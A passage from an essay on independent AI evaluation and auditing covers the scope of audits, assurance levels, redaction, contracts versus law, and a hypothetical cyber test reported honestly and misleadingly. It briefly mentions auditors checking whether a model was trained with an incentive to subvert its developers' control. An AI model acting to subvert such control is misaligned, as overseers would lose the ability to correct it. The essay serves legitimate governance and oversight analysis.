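| AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues describe it | Whatever the particular evaluation covers | Access, resources, control over the analysis, and open methods |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Models, incidents and company practices | A senior employee's access, editorial control and protection from retaliation |
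| Apollo Research's principles | A developer's claims about safety | Evaluators verify or disprove the claims and report publicly |
| OpenAI's principles, as Constantin reports them | Safety cases and safeguards | Scrutiny of the evidence, with time for repairs before publication |
| Assurance levels in Brundage and colleagues | The company as a whole | A stated level of confidence in the audit |
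| Kalkar and colleagues | A defined AI service in a defined use | No finding extends beyond its boundary |

An auditor could satisfy the recommendations in both of the last two rows by examining company-wide practices and stating which products and dates each conclusion covers. The recommendations seem to conflict because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, while Kalkar and colleagues don't want findings applied to a developer or brand in the abstract. But both object to judging the whole from a test of one part. Brundage and colleagues' reason is that isolated tests of a model miss risks from the organisation's hardware, staff and procedures.

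It would be harder to agree on who chooses the questions. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers and state its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine four such claims, including one that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.

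This approach is good for accountability because the developer commits to a statement that someone else can prove wrong. But a developer can avoid an awkward subject by making no claim about it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of checking the ones the company picked, and AEF-1 gives evaluators control over scope. OpenAI says it wants assessors to identify risks it may have missed, which they can do only if their contracts let them look beyond the written claims.

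The four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much an auditor had to take on trust. AAL-1 represents the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires deeper access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Publishing the level would let readers see quickly how deep a review went, but they could mistake "AAL-2" for a safety rating of the model when it describes the audit.

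### Secrecy and security

The sharpest conflict is over how many people may know a developer's secrets. In its letter, the Forum asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Apollo Research's own norms follow the principle of least privilege, which means sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. An evaluator can satisfy both by giving full access to only some of its staff, but each additional person who can copy a model or training method could leak it.

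Some security measures would also undermine the evaluation. GovAI suggests that developers could supervise evaluators, limit what they take off the premises, and require a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. In its letter, the Forum insists on candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but an engineer will say less with a supervisor in the room. A sensible compromise would be to supervise access to the model's files and training code but keep interviews private. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only part of the auditing team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, though the rest of the team must then trust colleagues who can't show them the evidence.

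Publication raises a different problem, because secrecy can protect either the public or the company. The Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's summary. Evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold, for example, test data on biological weapons or successful ways around safeguards. Few people would object to that, but Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, which is a commercial reason and, for anyone worried about the pace of AI, also a safety reason. The Forum's letter would allow redactions on either ground. Contracts should at least require the developer to state which ground it is relying on.

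The letter also specifies a "time-limited redaction process", which seems to limit how long a developer has to request redactions, not how long the text stays hidden. How long it should stay hidden depends on the secret. Evaluators can safely publish details of a software flaw once someone has repaired it, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. Each redaction could therefore have its own review date. The time that OpenAI's principles allow for repairs also needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, because a developer could otherwise delay publication of an embarrassing finding by working slowly on the repair.

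### One test, reported twice

Suppose Norwick gives Larkfield's model 40 hacking tasks. The model solves 14 of them, and the best model already on sale solves 13. Norwick recommends a monitor that cuts off users who probe hospital networks. Larkfield doesn't build one. It could report the test like this:

> Independent experts at Norwick tested the model before release and found its cyber abilities similar to those of models already available. After this review, we are launching our safest model yet.

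Every word of this might be defensible, since Norwick did find the two models similar and the launch did follow the review. But a reader will naturally conclude that the experts' verdict led to the launch. "Safest yet" is also vague. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Larkfield doesn't say which tests it means, or whether Norwick was involved in them.

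Larkfield could also report it like this:

> Norwick tested the March 3 version for ten working days with our cyber filters off. The model solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks, and the best model then on sale solved 13. A test of this size cannot rule out a much larger difference. Norwick did not test the filters or the three further weeks of training, and it does not approve models. Norwick recommended a monitor for attacks on hospitals. We have not built one, because our own tests suggest that the filters will stop such attacks. Norwick does not consider those tests sufficient. At our request, it removed two task descriptions that could help attackers, and no finding depends on them. I, Judith Marsh, chief executive, decided to release the model.

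The warning about size is easy to check. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' success rates and each attempted *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With rates of 35% and 32.5% and an *n* of 40, the standard error is about 10.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 points worse than the older model to 23 points better. This treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task could narrow the range. "In line with models already available" was a fair description of the scores, but the test could have missed a substantial increase in ability.

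Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down the hospital's computers. With the first report, Larkfield's spokesman can repeat that independent experts found nothing unusual, and reporters will call Norwick. With the second, that answer would contradict Larkfield's system card, and reporters will ask Marsh why she trusted the filters when the only outside experts who looked at the question did not.

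The hospital's lawyers would also prefer the second report because it shows that Larkfield knew of a specific precaution and decided against it. A cautious company lawyer would therefore probably recommend the first report, even though the second might help Larkfield if its tests of the filters were good. Few developers are likely to write the second report unless a contract or law requires it.

### What a contract can secure, and what needs law

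A willing developer and evaluator can agree by themselves on fixed fees, a minimum period of access, duties for the test environment, a right to publish and a rule that findings lapse. Either can enforce these terms, at least in principle. Standard contracts would save evaluators negotiating time and make it easier for them to refuse worse terms. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms partly to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, as Larkfield could if Norwick were the only evaluator to insist on the right to publish.

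Customers can put pressure on developers before any law is passed. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make auditing a condition of buying AI systems, especially for health and defence. A government could require the signed release decision in the same way. This would affect only developers that wanted to sell to that government.

Some contract promises are hard to enforce because an evaluator that depends on a developer for access is unlikely to sue it over a misleading press release or a missing signature. A regulator with the power to demand the signed decision, and to penalise a false one, would not depend on the developer for an invitation to test its next model. Only law can stop a developer from avoiding outside review altogether, or from refusing to contract with evaluators that insist on these terms. The Forum's signatories accept that voluntary conditions are not enough,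 and want them "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

The hospital never signed anything, so while Larkfield and Norwick can agree on which of them will ultimately pay, they can't take away the hospital's claim or require it to sue Norwick first. The EU's new product liability rules expressly prevent a developer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Elsewhere, courts and legislatures have to decide how much a favourable test counts against someone who had no say in its terms.

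In a contract, Larkfield could give outsiders extra protection by promising to compensate anyone harmed during a test. In many legal systems, it could also let those people enforce the promise themselves. It could promise to notify them too. But nobody can make Larkfield offer such terms, and a victim who doesn't know the contract exists can't rely on it. Only a law can give every victim a right to prompt notice, the relevant records and compensation, whatever the developer and the evaluator agreed.
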